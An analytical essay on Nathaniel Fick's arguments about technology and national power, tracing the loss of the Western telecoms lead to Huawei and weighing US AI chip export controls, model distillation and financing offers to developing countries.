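# Nathaniel Fick on AI and US-China technology competition

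## Fick's post and his case that technology decides national power

Nathaniel Fick was the first US ambassador at large for cyberspace and digital policy, a State Department post he held from September 2022 to January 2025. In testimony, lectures and interviews, he argued that a country's power increasingly depends on its ability to innovate in technology. He also argued that China had already taken one strategic industry, telecommunications equipment, from the United States and its allies, and would try to do the same in artificial intelligence.

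Fick, born in 1977, came to diplomacy from the military and business. He led Marine platoons in Afghanistan and Iraq, ran the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, from 2009, and in 2012 became chief executive of Endgame, a cybersecurity software company that Elastic bought in 2019. Shortly before he took office, Fick, Miscik and colleagues (2022), in *Confronting Reality in Cyberspace*, proposed a foreign policy for what they called a fragmented internet. Since December 2025 he has been chief strategy officer for equities at the investment firm Cerberus. In his first long interview in office, CyberScoop's *From ‘Generation Kill’ to driving digital diplomacy*, he stated two convictions from his earlier career that recur in his later arguments. He said that diplomacy should be the tool of first resort, because as a Marine he had lived with the results of its failure,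 and that private companies had most of the talent and capacity to innovate.

The Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy (CDP), which Fick led, opened in April 2022 and combined work that several State Department offices had done separately. One division dealt with cyberattacks and rules for how states behave online, another with telecoms networks and technical standards, and a third with internet freedom. Fick described some of the early work to the Defense Writers Group (2023), a forum for defence reporters. His first diplomatic trip was to Bucharest, to seek votes for Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the American candidate to lead the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency. She later defeated a Russian former Huawei executive for the post. Fick also travelled to Albania, which received $25 million in American help after an Iranian cyberattack.

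The bureau did this with few people and little money. Fick put its staff at 115 in April 2023, and *Cyber Diplomacy* (Love-Grayer, 2025), testimony from GAO, the audit office of Congress, put its funding at about $24 million a year for 108 positions. CDP also shared AI policy with a separate office, that of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology, which led the department's strategy on AI and quantum computing. Fick told Congress that he oversaw both offices, but according to Love-Grayer the envoy's office reported directly to the secretary of state.

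Fick's State Department bureau, CDP, had no authority over export controls, which matter a great deal in competition with China. These are government rules that forbid the sale of listed goods, software or services to foreign buyers or require a license for it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the controls on advanced chips, and GAO counted 585 funded positions there in fiscal year 2024, more than five times CDP's number. At the hearing published as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Protecting Emerging Technologies for Peace and Stability in the Indo-Pacific* (2024), Fick testified beside Thea Rozman Kendler, the Commerce official in charge of export administration. He could coordinate with her and with foreign governments, but he did not write the rules.

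The State Department dismantled most of this arrangement after Fick left. On 11 July 2025 it fired between nine and eleven CDP staff and began to break up the bureau, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The cybersecurity division went to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, and the digital freedom office in effect closed. The rest of CDP was moved under the undersecretary for economic growth and no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary. A department spokesperson defended the wider reorganisation, saying it removed outdated or duplicative offices. CDP had expected to take over AI specialists from the special envoy's office, but a former official quoted in Nextgov's *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* (2025) said the layoffs had largely eliminated that office too.

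The ambassador's post was vacant until August 2026, when the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Adam Cassady, a telecoms official at the Commerce Department. Nextgov's *Senate confirms Adam Cassady to run State Department cyberspace bureau* (2026) reports that his authority under the new structure is not entirely clear. Matishak's *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate* recounts that at his April hearing he declined to take a position on selling advanced chips to China.

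### "Downstream" of innovation

Fick gave the fullest version of his central thesis to the Defense Writers Group on 12 April 2023. He proposed that innovation, like geography and demography, underlies the economic and military strength by which people usually measure national power. A country's coastline and the age of its population shape what its economy and army can become, and in his view the capacity to innovate now works in a similar way. He called it "increasingly foundational", with GDP and military capacity "increasingly downstream" of it. Almost everything in the country's future would therefore depend on keeping an edge in the technologies that matter. He advised governments to work out where they are strong now and defend those positions with companies and as many allies as possible, since no country could do it alone.

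In November 2023, Fick told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in his *Statement for the Record* that "tech is the game" in geopolitical competition (Fick, 2023).

This is a stronger claim than another that Fick often made alongside it. On Microsoft president Brad Smith's podcast, Tools and Weapons, he said that "technology is eating foreign policy now", meaning that diplomats can no longer handle human rights, climate or arms control without understanding technology. That weaker claim is easy to accept, but technology could come up in every negotiation without deciding which country is powerful, so the stronger claim needs its own evidence.

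Fick drew some of his evidence from Ukraine, citing three examples in FCW's *U.S. cyberspace ambassador lays out technology’s role in geopolitical contests*. The government in Kyiv kept running because it had moved its systems to the cloud before the Russian invasion, satellite links kept people connected, and Microsoft and others pushed out software updates fast enough to blunt Russian cyberattacks. These examples show technology changing what a state at war can do, but they fit his thesis imperfectly because much of the technology came from foreign companies. Ukraine gained from access to innovation and from having the right partners, so Fick's reference to the innovative capacity of "a country or a coalition" matters. He also acknowledged, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Advancing Cyber Diplomacy* (2023), that much of the fighting relied on trenches, tanks and artillery.

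The comparison with geography has its own problem. Geography hardly changes, and subsidies cannot improve it, yet Fick's main historical example is a technological lead that disappeared in about two decades. His argument also requires innovation to shape wealth and military strength more than they shape innovation, but the influence plainly runs both ways. In his own account of telecoms, Chinese state money came early and technical strength followed. Much of his thesis depends on the word "increasingly", which is the part he supported least. He offered no measure showing that GDP is more "downstream" today than it was in the age of steam or electricity. A weaker version of the thesis withstands these objections, namely that falling behind in a few core technologies can cost a country wealth and security that it cannot quickly buy back.

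Fick changed his framing to suit his audience. In his Senate statement on AI of 15 November 2023, he never named China. He put an "affirmative vision" first, his term for arguing from the benefits of shared technology instead of from opposition to Beijing, and partnership second. Third, he mentioned unnamed "adversaries and competitors" who were investing in an authoritarian view of technology. Two months later, in *Statement for the Record*, Fick (2024) gave the House subcommittee on the Indo-Pacific nearly the same thesis but named China in the next paragraph. He said China uses all elements of national power to "build economic and technical dependencies, and lock-in long-term influence", and that it uses subsidies to export authoritarian ideas along with equipment.

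This does not show that Fick had changed his mind, because he had spoken bluntly about China and Huawei in March and April 2023, well before either hearing. He had also told reporters that constantly talking about China and Russia was poor diplomacy, since smaller countries do not like to be told to choose. The House subcommittee covered the Indo-Pacific, so leaving China out would have been strange.

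The premise of American technological primacy carried over into the new administration more fully than the bureau did. *Statement of Adam Cassady* (Cassady, 2026) also opens by describing the United States as the world's leading technological power, and it gives free enterprise much of the credit.

### The lost lead in telecoms

Fick's main historical evidence is the market for the equipment that phone companies buy to build their networks. He gave his fullest account in a lecture at the Council on Foreign Relations on 14 March 2023. In the mid-1990s, he recalled, the United States, Europe, South Korea and Japan had a lead that felt insurmountable, with firms such as Motorola, Lucent (the owner of Bell Labs), Alcatel, Nokia and Ericsson. "We lost it," he said. By his account, China subsidised Huawei, its largest equipment maker, for two decades, and rivals had to accept thinner margins to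 compete. This left them less to spend on research, gaps opened in what their products could do, and some of the companies went out of business. The remaining contest was between Huawei and the smaller Chinese firm ZTE on one side and, on the other, what US officials call trusted infrastructure, meaning networks, cables and data centres whose suppliers they consider free of control by hostile states.

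A month later, with the defence reporters, he blamed theft of intellectual property as well as the subsidies, and put some of the blame at home, saying that "we took our eye off the ball". In June 2023, at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, he went further on both points. According to The Register's *US cyber ambassador says China knows how to steal its way*, Fick said that Western firms had grown complacent and governments had stopped watching. He said China stole the core technology for next-generation wireless networks and then backed Huawei and ZTE in deals on less than competitive terms. But The Register also quoted him conceding that the policy had "catalyzed a domestic innovative capacity", and that European operators found Huawei's equipment "quite competitive and in some cases better".

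That concession makes Fick's account more worrying for Washington, because in his view the theft and subsidies produced a real competitor. If Huawei were only a copier dependent on state money, its position would collapse once the theft or the money stopped.

Other sources back Fick's point about state support. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that Huawei made some good decisions but owes its rise to industrial policies that suppressed competition for nearly two decades. An interviewee in The Diplomat's *‘Wireless Wars’* (2023) put the subsidies at tens of billions of dollars and said they paid for research into cheaper, more reliable equipment that used less power. The Wall Street Journal calculated in 2019 that Huawei had received as much as $75 billion in support, more than half of it loans and credit from state lenders.

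Huawei disputed this, replying that government research grants had come to less than 0.3 percent of its revenue over the previous ten years. Both figures can be right, because grants were a small part of the Journal's total. Credit matters more than grants to Fick's argument, because a cheap loan to a foreign phone company lowers the real price of Huawei's equipment without appearing as a subsidy in Huawei's accounts. Still, a total for state support does not show how much of the margin lost by Huawei's rivals was due to that support, and how much to Huawei's lower costs or a shrinking market. Fick's argument depends on the link between state support and that lost margin, but he gave no figures for it.

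The evidence on theft is also mixed. Cisco sued Huawei in 2003, alleging that it had copied Cisco's software, and Huawei agreed to remove disputed code before the companies settled. But the case concerned internet routers, not the wireless networks in Fick's story. A former security adviser at Nortel, the Canadian equipment maker, said in 2012 that hackers who appeared to work from China had been inside the company's systems for years. There is no public proof that what they took reached Huawei.

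The timing of the Western collapse weakens the case that China was the main cause. Lucent's crisis began in 2000 and 2001, when the telecoms investment boom ended and many customers to which it had lent money could not repay it. Huawei sold little outside China then. Lucent merged with Alcatel in 2006. Nortel, weakened by the same crash and by an accounting scandal, filed for bankruptcy in 2009, and Motorola sold most of its network business to Nokia Siemens Networks in 2011. Huawei had become a serious competitor by the time of these last two exits, so Fick's mechanism fits Nortel and Motorola better than it fits Lucent, though both companies also caused some of their own problems.

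*The Huawei Moment*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces the original American lead partly to government investment and support. It treats the exact causes of the lead's loss as a matter of debate, with antitrust pressure among those commonly suggested. American Affairs' *Who Lost Lucent?* raises the question of why there is no American equipment company, which Fick's account leaves open. Subsidised competition from China can explain why everybody's margins fell, but it cannot by itself explain why the American firms disappeared, since Ericsson and Nokia also faced Huawei and are still in business.

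American policy, bad management and a financial crash weakened the incumbents, and a state-backed rival then made recovery much harder. Fick's account is best read as describing the second stage. His remarks about complacency are consistent with this reading, but his shorter versions of the story are not.

Later events support another of his points, that a lost lead is hard to win back. Washington put Huawei on an export blacklist in 2019, but the company's share of the world telecoms equipment market rose from 29 percent in early 2018 to 31 percent by 2024, according to *Backfire* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank critical of the sanctions. The interviewee in The Diplomat suspected that Huawei was by then surviving on state money after losing nearly 30 percent of its revenue. Even if that is right, no American supplier took its place.

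### From networks to AI

At the Hudson Institute, Fick warned that China would run the same "playbook" in cloud computing, AI and every other core technology unless a coalition of countries stopped it, Bloomberg reported.

The telecoms precedent applies to some parts of AI more than others. The AI stack consists of the layers needed to run AI: chips, data centres, cloud services, models and applications. Data centres and cloud services look most like telecoms, because they are expensive, customers commit to them for years, and a government that offers cheap credit can win the contract. The pattern of prices and margins that Fick describes could recur there with few changes.

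Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so it can spread without a loan, a tender or a supplier's engineers. Free models can squeeze the margins of companies that charge for theirs, and in that respect the old mechanism might work faster than it did in telecoms. But a customer can replace a downloaded model far more easily than a phone company can replace thousands of base stations, so the lock-in that made Huawei's gains so durable is weaker for models.

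The starting positions also differ. The United States put Huawei on its export blacklist when the company already had more than a quarter of the world market. In AI, Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, when, as Fick told the Senate a year later, American companies led the world. Fick also thought AI differed from other technologies in that a capable system helps to build a more capable one, so an early advantage compounds. If he is right, a subsidised latecomer should find it harder to do in AI what Huawei did in telecoms, and the Huawei precedent he cites is a weaker guide to AI.

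## Whether the United States can keep its lead in AI: export controls and faster innovation

In April 2023, a reporter at the Defense Writers Group asked Fick whether AI was helping cyberattackers or defenders more. Fick answered that a lead in AI compounds because a capable AI system, unlike a great new firewall, helps to build its successor. A country that starts behind, he said, may therefore never close the gap.

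In the same answer he said there was "a very limited ability to constrain the proliferation" of AI. He compared it with drones, on which the United States had a monopoly around 2010 that it has since lost. In November, at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing published as *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024), he went further, saying that controlling access to such technologies in the software era was "somewhere between very difficult and impossible". He argued that if North Korea, poor, isolated and under sanctions, could develop nuclear weapons, developing sophisticated software should be a lot easier. He concluded that America's greatest strength lay in innovating and "running faster".

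These claims are in tension. If rivals can get whatever American labs build, it is not obvious why the gap would ever become impossible to close.

### Whether a lead compounds when a rival can copy

Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not Fick's, that AI capability doubles every six months and a follower copies each advance eight months after the leader makes it. Eight months is one and a third doublings, so the leader is 2^(8/6), or about 2.5, times as capable as the follower. That ratio stays the same even as the leader's capability compounds, because the follower makes the same gains eight months later.

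The gap will widen as Fick described only if the follower has to depend on its own, weaker systems. If the follower starts 2.5 times behind and doubles every seven months while the leader doubles every six, the leader will be almost seven times ahead after five years. The compounding claim therefore requires something that keeps the follower's growth slower than the leader's, which a late start alone will not do.

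The copying case also separates two things that policy might change. If American labs shorten the doubling time from six months to four and the lag stays at eight, the leader is four times ahead instead of 2.5. Lengthening the lag to twelve months, with the old doubling time, has the same effect. Running faster works on the doubling time, while export controls and better security work on the lag. Fick's two policies therefore fit together better than his two claims do. (Nobody has an agreed unit of AI capability, so the numbers show only the direction of each effect.)

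The record so far looks more like the copying case. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Chan (2026) estimated in testimony to a House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, that China's top models were "several months or more" behind in April 2026. In December 2026, the best open-weight models were Chinese, but they still trailed the leading American systems by some months. Three years after Fick's remark, the American lead remained but had not grown much.

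In Fick's favour, these comparisons cover only released models, and a lab can use a stronger system in its own research before outsiders can copy it. The kind of advantage he described would build up inside the lab first, where it would be hard for outsiders to measure.

One way to copy is distillation, in which a follower sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The follower does not need the leader's code or trained parameters. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Johnson (2026) reported in *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* that the agencies named six firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and alleged millions of exchanges since late 2024. Moonshot allegedly drew on 18 American models. The agencies said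 that the companies spread their requests across many accounts, cloud providers and resellers to avoid detection, and that Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice without directing it.

The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Chan also wants it stopped but thinks it explains less of the companies' progress. He told Congress that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese labs have published real innovations that American researchers recognise. For example, DeepSeek developed a way for a model to process long texts with less computation, which it is unlikely to have learned from another model's answers. Johnson notes that distillation is also common in legitimate work. American AI companies face lawsuits over the material they used to train their own models.

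Fick's argument does not depend on the exact share. To the extent that followers use distillation, their progress is tied to the leader's, which keeps the lag short. Distillation also makes faster innovation less effective on its own, because rivals can learn more from each stronger model that an American lab sells. Fick was alert to theft, telling senators of a "very real threat to the security of our most advanced AI systems" and pointing to the security pledges among the voluntary commitments, the non-binding promises that AI companies had made to the White House. But those pledges were mainly about cybersecurity and testing, and a rival can distill a model through a customer account without breaking in.

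### What governments can control

The North Korea comparison supports a weaker conclusion than Fick drew from it. Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building a nuclear bomb, but it did not test one until 2006, more than a decade after the first international crisis over its nuclear programme. The comparison shows that a determined state can eventually succeed despite sanctions, but not that delaying it is worthless. In a field where capability might double in months, even a one-year delay is significant.

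An advanced AI model also differs from ordinary software. Anyone who has the file can easily copy a finished model, but training a new one takes thousands of specialised chips. North Korea's hardest problem was also physical, since it had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium. The comparison therefore fits chips better than software, because North Korea built its own supply of the scarce material under embargo, as China is now trying to do with chips.

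Washington has since briefly controlled access to software too. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, a leading American AI company, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) treats the order as part of what is in practice a licensing system. The order could work because Anthropic had kept the models' trained parameters to itself and could cut customers off. No agency could withdraw an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. So Fick's "impossible" holds for open-weight models, but "very difficult" is more accurate for models that a company runs on servers it controls, given what distillation can extract from them. The order also interrupted Anthropic's business for nearly three weeks, which is in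 tension with a policy of running faster.

Fick treated chips differently from software, though he did not state the distinction explicitly. When the committee's chairman, Ben Cardin, asked what would restrain countries that ignore American rules, Fick put speed first, export controls on the most advanced semiconductors second, and international norms third. He called the export controls a "small yard high fence approach", a Biden administration phrase for strict controls on a few technologies. Minutes later, in the same reply as the North Korea comparison, he again endorsed export controls, "where we think it can be effective". The Washington Times (2023) built its story on that comparison and left out his support for chip controls, so its readers could easily have concluded that he had given up on export controls altogether.

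There is a strong case for treating chips differently, because a government that can influence a few firms can restrict the supply. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands produces.

Fick saw the same concentration as a weakness. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2023, he guessed that almost everyone in the room was carrying a TSMC product, and said that the supply chain had to become more diverse even if that was somewhat more expensive and less convenient. His personal hypothesis was that the United States was leaving an era of "really laissez-faire techno capitalism" for one of industrial policy. He cited export controls and the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking, as examples.

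On the day of that lecture, the State Department launched the International Technology Security and Innovation Fund, its share of the CHIPS Act money. (Fick said "Information" instead of "International".) Congress gave the fund $500 million over five years, about one percent of the roughly $50 billion the act set aside for semiconductors. The department has spent some of the money on reviews of the chip industry in countries such as Costa Rica, Panama and Vietnam, which could take on more of the assembly, testing and packaging of chips. That might spread the last stages of production more widely, but it does very little to reduce dependence on TSMC for the most advanced chips.

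### How the chip controls work

The Biden administration began its export controls on AI chips with two Nvidia products, the A100 and H100. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), officials privately told Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, in August 2022 that it now needed a licence to sell them to China. The officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could get H100s and while China's own ability to make chips was still limited.

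The general rules followed on 7 October 2022. A seller needs a licence to send China any chip above a set level of performance, or the equipment for making advanced chips. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so TSMC has to comply. Americans need a licence to help Chinese plants produce advanced chips, even if no goods cross a border.

At first the performance test measured both how fast a chip computes and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips for China, the A800 and H800, that computed about as fast as the originals on most AI work but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange part of the test, which brought both chips under the export controls.

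That episode bears on Fick's April 2023 praise for a new executive order on commercial spyware. He liked that it was "not a static tool like an entity list", which is a blacklist of named companies. A company can escape such a list by reincorporating under another name or in another country. The order instead described factors that would rule out a product, whoever sold it. Fick did not apply the idea to chips, and the chip rules show that it has limits. A performance threshold is also a rule about characteristics, and Nvidia designed around it within weeks because its engineers could see from the published number exactly how much performance was allowed. Factors that require judgement, like those for spyware, are harder to design around, but they leave honest sellers less sure of what is legal.

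Since then Washington has loosened some of the controls. *Export Controls* (2025), from CNAS, the think tank Fick once led, describes the August 2025 decision to let Nvidia and AMD sell a range of AI chips to China in return for a 15 percent payment to the US government. In January 2026 new licensing rules reopened a route for Nvidia to sell its more powerful H200 there. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found "mixed signals" in that month's events, because members of Congress were at the same time pushing to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips.

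### The argument over the controls

Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under Biden, thinks the controls on chipmaking equipment have worked. In Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race With Relaxed US Controls* (2026), he says they have left Chinese chips "a couple of generations" behind the best. He rejects the argument that American companies need the revenue from China, saying that there are plenty of other places to build data centres and that American chips would only give Chinese industry a foundation for its own. Estevez is defending his own policy, but Chan, who is more sceptical of controls, describes the same bottleneck. Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's best machines, so they pass each wafer through older ones several times, which ruins more chips and makes the good ones more expensive.

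David Feith, who worked on technology at the National Security Council, makes a stronger claim in *AI and the American Dream*. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that computing power will probably decide the contest and that China's best chips are falling further behind, largely because of the controls. Tarun Chhabra, another former White House technology official, argues more narrowly in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He says China has the engineers, electricity and money, so hardware is holding it back, for a limited period. He and his interviewer agree that the right test of the controls is where China would be without them. By that test, a strong Chinese model doesn't prove that the controls failed, although nobody can observe how China would have done without them.

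Critics accept some of this but worry about the later effects. Chan told Congress that the controls have slowed China's AI in the near term but may speed up its chip industry in the long run. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, but he said the American restrictions made this an urgent national programme. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, and Chinese suppliers had nearly 41 percent in 2025. Chinese factories aim to raise production of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one to two years.

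*Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also criticizes the US government for using the controls to raise revenue and as leverage in trade talks, as well as for security. It opposes expanding them further. It also reports that Nvidia expects no meaningful H200 shipments to China soon, partly because Beijing restricts them too. That weakens the case for selling chips to keep China dependent on them, since Beijing apparently doesn't want to depend on them.

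Much of this dispute is about timing. If early advantages in AI compound, as Fick claims, delaying China by a few years matters a great deal, and a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry in the 2030s may come too late to change the outcome. If a follower can stay a steady few months behind, the delay helps less and China's eventual self-sufficiency matters more. Fick never linked compounding to chip controls in his testimony, but it is a better argument for them than the reasons he gave there.

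Smugglers also evade the controls. An opinion article from the Daily Caller News Foundation describes two American smuggling cases from early 2026. In the first, a network acquired Nvidia processors through front buyers and relabelled them under an invented brand before sending them towards China. In the second, prosecutors charged three people, alleging that they ordered about 750 servers. If each server held eight processors, a common arrangement, that would be 6,000 chips, nearly three times what DeepSeek reported using for V3 but far fewer than the hundreds of thousands that American companies are installing. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in April 2026, would require companies to verify that their chips stay in authorised places. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), an expert comment on the bill, argues that hardware controls alone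 will not prevent China from developing advanced AI.

Renting chips is easier than smuggling them, since a Chinese company can train a model in a data centre in another country without bringing any chips into China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported that month. It is too early to know the rule's effect, but unnamed sources told The Business Times in November that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to such data centres. If that is right, computing power limits what a follower can do, however well it copies, and Fick had good reason to exempt chips from his pessimism about control.

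### What running faster requires

Fick wanted the United States to run faster mostly by protecting the conditions in which American companies had already done well. In March 2023 he attributed American dominance in cloud computing to an immigration policy that attracted talented people and to tax and regulatory policies that encouraged new businesses. He defended the voluntary commitments partly because they would not slow companies down in a race. But he did not want companies left entirely to themselves. In Tools and Weapons' *U.S. Ambassador Nate Fick* (2024), he said that innovation would stay the "North Star" of AI policy but that Washington would be less laissez-faire than it had been with earlier technologies.

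The United States is spending much more on AI than China. Chan reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors in AI, planned about $53 billion over three years. But American developers already complain of electricity shortages, and Chan cites an International Energy Agency estimate that American data centres will use more than twice as much power in 2030 as in 2024. China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025 alone. Chan also questions whether there is a single race. He says Chinese policymakers care less about building the most capable general system than about cheap models, wide use and robots, so the United States could lead at the frontier while China leads in factories.

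Fick returned to the subject at Dartmouth College in November 2025, ten months after leaving office. The Dartmouth's *Former U.S. ambassador-at-large Nathaniel Fick ’99 praises America’s ‘successful innovation economy’* (2025) reports that when asked about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, he said he was a "little queasy" about technology companies' power because they lack the checks that bind governments. The article reports no remarks by him on chips, and he appears not to have commented publicly on the H200 sales, the distillation advisory or the order against Anthropic.

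Fick was firmest on immigration, saying that the country "cannot win a global technology competition over time" without a steady stream of immigrants. Chan testified that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at leading AI conferences in 2022, which is one reason to take Fick's view seriously. Where these researchers choose to work affects how fast both the United States and China advance, and chip controls do nothing to keep them in the United States.

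## Offering other countries an alternative to Chinese technology

A technological lead brings Washington little influence in a country that buys its phone networks and data centres from China. Fick called countries that had not aligned with either Washington or Beijing on technology "middle-ground states". In March 2023, he said the contest over networks was taking place largely in the developing economies of Africa and Southeast Asia. His plan for winning it covered what American officials should say to these countries and what they should help them pay for.

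### The affirmative vision

On 2 February 2023, Fick told a German Marshall Fund event that American policy on the internet "should not be all anti-Russia or anti-China". He said "that message doesn't resonate" with the many states that are unaligned by history and by choice, The Washington Times (2023) reported. He wanted officials to put the benefits of technology first in all their policies, according to Nextgov's *US Cyber Diplomat Calls for Bolstering American Advantage in Global Tech Policy* (2023). Six weeks later, at the Council on Foreign Relations, he asked whether it was effective to walk into a small Southeast Asian country, pound the table and say "you're with us or you're against us", and said this worked no better than it did with his teenage daughters.

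An earlier secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, had tried something close to that. According to the Aspen Institute, he warned governments on a tour of Europe in February 2019 that they could lose access to American intelligence, and perhaps American bases, if they took Chinese 5G equipment and the cheap loans that came with it. That threat had some force with allies, but a country with no American bases and little shared intelligence has less to lose.

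Fick wanted the alternative to be politically easier for small states to accept. He told the Defense Writers Group in April 2023 that governments in the Indo-Pacific have to live beside China, and that a positive vision would let them side with the United States "without appearing to be forced to make a choice". They could say they had picked an open and secure network for their citizens' sake.

A country can also use both Western and Chinese suppliers. In Malaysia, Ericsson built the first national 5G network, and in late 2024 the company building the second one chose Huawei and ZTE. This is a sensible result for a middle-ground state, because suppliers from both sides compete for its business and it has refused neither great power.

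The vision also has to be attractive. Tomicah Tillemann, of the investment firm Haun Ventures, told Fick at the Council that people could choose between a Chinese system that would collect their data to manipulate them politically and an American one that would do it to manipulate them commercially. Fick agreed that many people saw it that way. He pointed to President Biden's call for a federal privacy law, which Congress had not passed when Fick left office.

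Rivalry with China always remained part of Fick's case. When he asked Congress for money in January 2024, he spoke of "pushing back against pervasive PRC influence". *Digital Solidarity* (Handrinos, 2024) reports that in a talk that autumn, he gave five examples of tech diplomacy, one of which was a Pacific cable that would pre-empt Chinese infrastructure. Foreign governments read such statements, so the offer has to be good enough to appeal to buyers who know why Washington is making it.

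### What a network costs over its life

Fick conceded at the Council that it was very hard for any Western vendor "to beat Huawei on price on day one", but said that a smart buyer looks at the total cost of ownership over the life of the equipment. He said this includes upgrades, the quality of support, political risk and the conditions attached to what he called predatory financing. He also said that his bureau was working on "creative financing mechanisms" to narrow the gap in the initial price.

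A hypothetical example shows why Fick also needed the financing. A Chinese company offers a network for 100 and charges 15 a year to maintain it, while a Western company charges 130 and then 11 a year. Over ten years the Chinese network costs 250 and the Western one 240, so Fick's argument holds here, but the buyer has to pay 30 more at the start for the Western network.

But the buyer pays the extra 30 now and gets it back slowly. If it borrows at 8 percent, ten yearly payments of 1 are worth about 6.71 today. The Chinese bid then costs 100 + 15 × 6.71, or about 201, and the Western bid costs 130 + 11 × 6.71, or about 204. The two bids cost the same at an interest rate of about 5.6 percent, and many developing countries borrow at higher rates.

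A cheap loan can change the order again, whichever side provides it:

| Offer | Paid at the start | Paid each year for ten years | Cost today at 8 percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese, no loan | 100 | 15.0 | 201 |
| Western, no loan | 130 | 11.0 | 204 |
| Western, 30 lent at 3 percent | 100 | 14.5 | 197 |
| Chinese, all 100 lent at 2 percent | 0 | 26.1 | 175 |
| Western, all 130 lent at 2 percent | 0 | 25.5 | 171 |

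Western lenders can beat a Chinese bid that comes without credit by lending just the extra 30 at 3 percent. But if a Chinese state bank finances the whole network, they have to finance the whole Western network on nearly the same terms. In this example, they would lose if they charged more than about 2.9 percent. Better equipment and support give the Western seller a small advantage, which a difference in credit terms can easily cancel.

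Political risk is harder to price. A one in ten chance of having to replace the Chinese equipment after five years, at a cost of 100, would add almost 7 to the Chinese bid in today's money. If neither side offered loans, this would make the Western bid cheaper again. The risk is real, since Congress has provided nearly $5 billion to remove Chinese equipment from small American networks. But a foreign buyer could fairly answer that Washington creates much of this risk by blacklisting the supplier.

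A trusted network in an allied country also benefits the United States. Asked about the Philippines, Fick said that allies without a trusted network could not exchange information in a military crisis. Manila would pay for such a network and Washington would share the benefit, so a Philippine official who counts only local costs will undervalue it. This seems a better reason for American subsidies than the claim that Western equipment is cheaper in the long run. Even some rich buyers had not accepted that claim. Fick noted that the hotel hosting the Munich Security Conference had a cell tower on its roof with Huawei equipment.

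### Whether countries had turned against Chinese loans

Fick thought the argument had become easier to make. "The bloom is off the rose," he said in March 2023 of the Belt and Road Initiative, under which China has financed and built infrastructure abroad since 2013. Its Digital Silk Road covers telecoms and other technology. He said countries were now seeing the long-term price of what they had accepted, but gave no figures.

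The debts are coming due. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, estimated that developing countries owed China $35 billion in repayments in 2025. Italy left the Belt and Road Initiative in 2023, and Panama left in 2025. But Christoph Nedopil of Griffith University counted about $124 billion of new Chinese construction contracts and investment in Belt and Road countries in the first half of 2025, more than in any earlier half-year. Governments can be warier of borrowing from Beijing and still want Chinese companies to build things, so Fick was probably right about the loans and too hopeful about what would follow. Huawei's share of the world telecoms market did not fall in those years either.

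The University of Navarra's *Las subastas de 5G en Latinoamérica no vetan a Huawei* argues that political and economic instability leaves many Latin American countries poorly placed to refuse Huawei. Chinese companies already equip most of the region's 3G and 4G networks. Beijing rejects the accusation that it draws countries into a debt trap. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in Kenya in January 2022 that people who did not want Africa to develop had invented the story.

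### Costa Rica

Costa Rica was the closest Fick came to a success among the smaller states. Ransomware attacks crippled its government in 2022, and in March 2023 the White House announced $25 million in cybersecurity aid. Fick said the work there was similar to what the United States had done in Albania.

In August 2023, the government of Costa Rican President Rodrigo Chaves issued a decree on 5G security. Centroamérica360's *Empresa china Huawei sufre nueva derrota legal en batalla por 5G* explains that the decree excluded companies from countries that had not signed the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. China has not signed it. Chaves called membership "the clearest standard", according to The Tico Times' *Costa Rica Excludes China from 5G Tech Bidders*. The standard is clear but crude, because the treaty covers criminal law and police cooperation and does not address whether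 a company's equipment is secure.

Digital Watch's *Costa Rica’s 5G network contract to exclude China due to cybersecurity regulations* records that China's embassy objected and some Costa Rican lawmakers had concerns. Huawei went to court for an exception and lost a ruling. The technology minister, Paula Bogantes, welcomed the ruling for putting users and national security ahead of one company's interests. At the 2024 dinner where Fick gave his five examples, she asked, "you don't want a thief living with you, right?" to explain how her country chose its partners.

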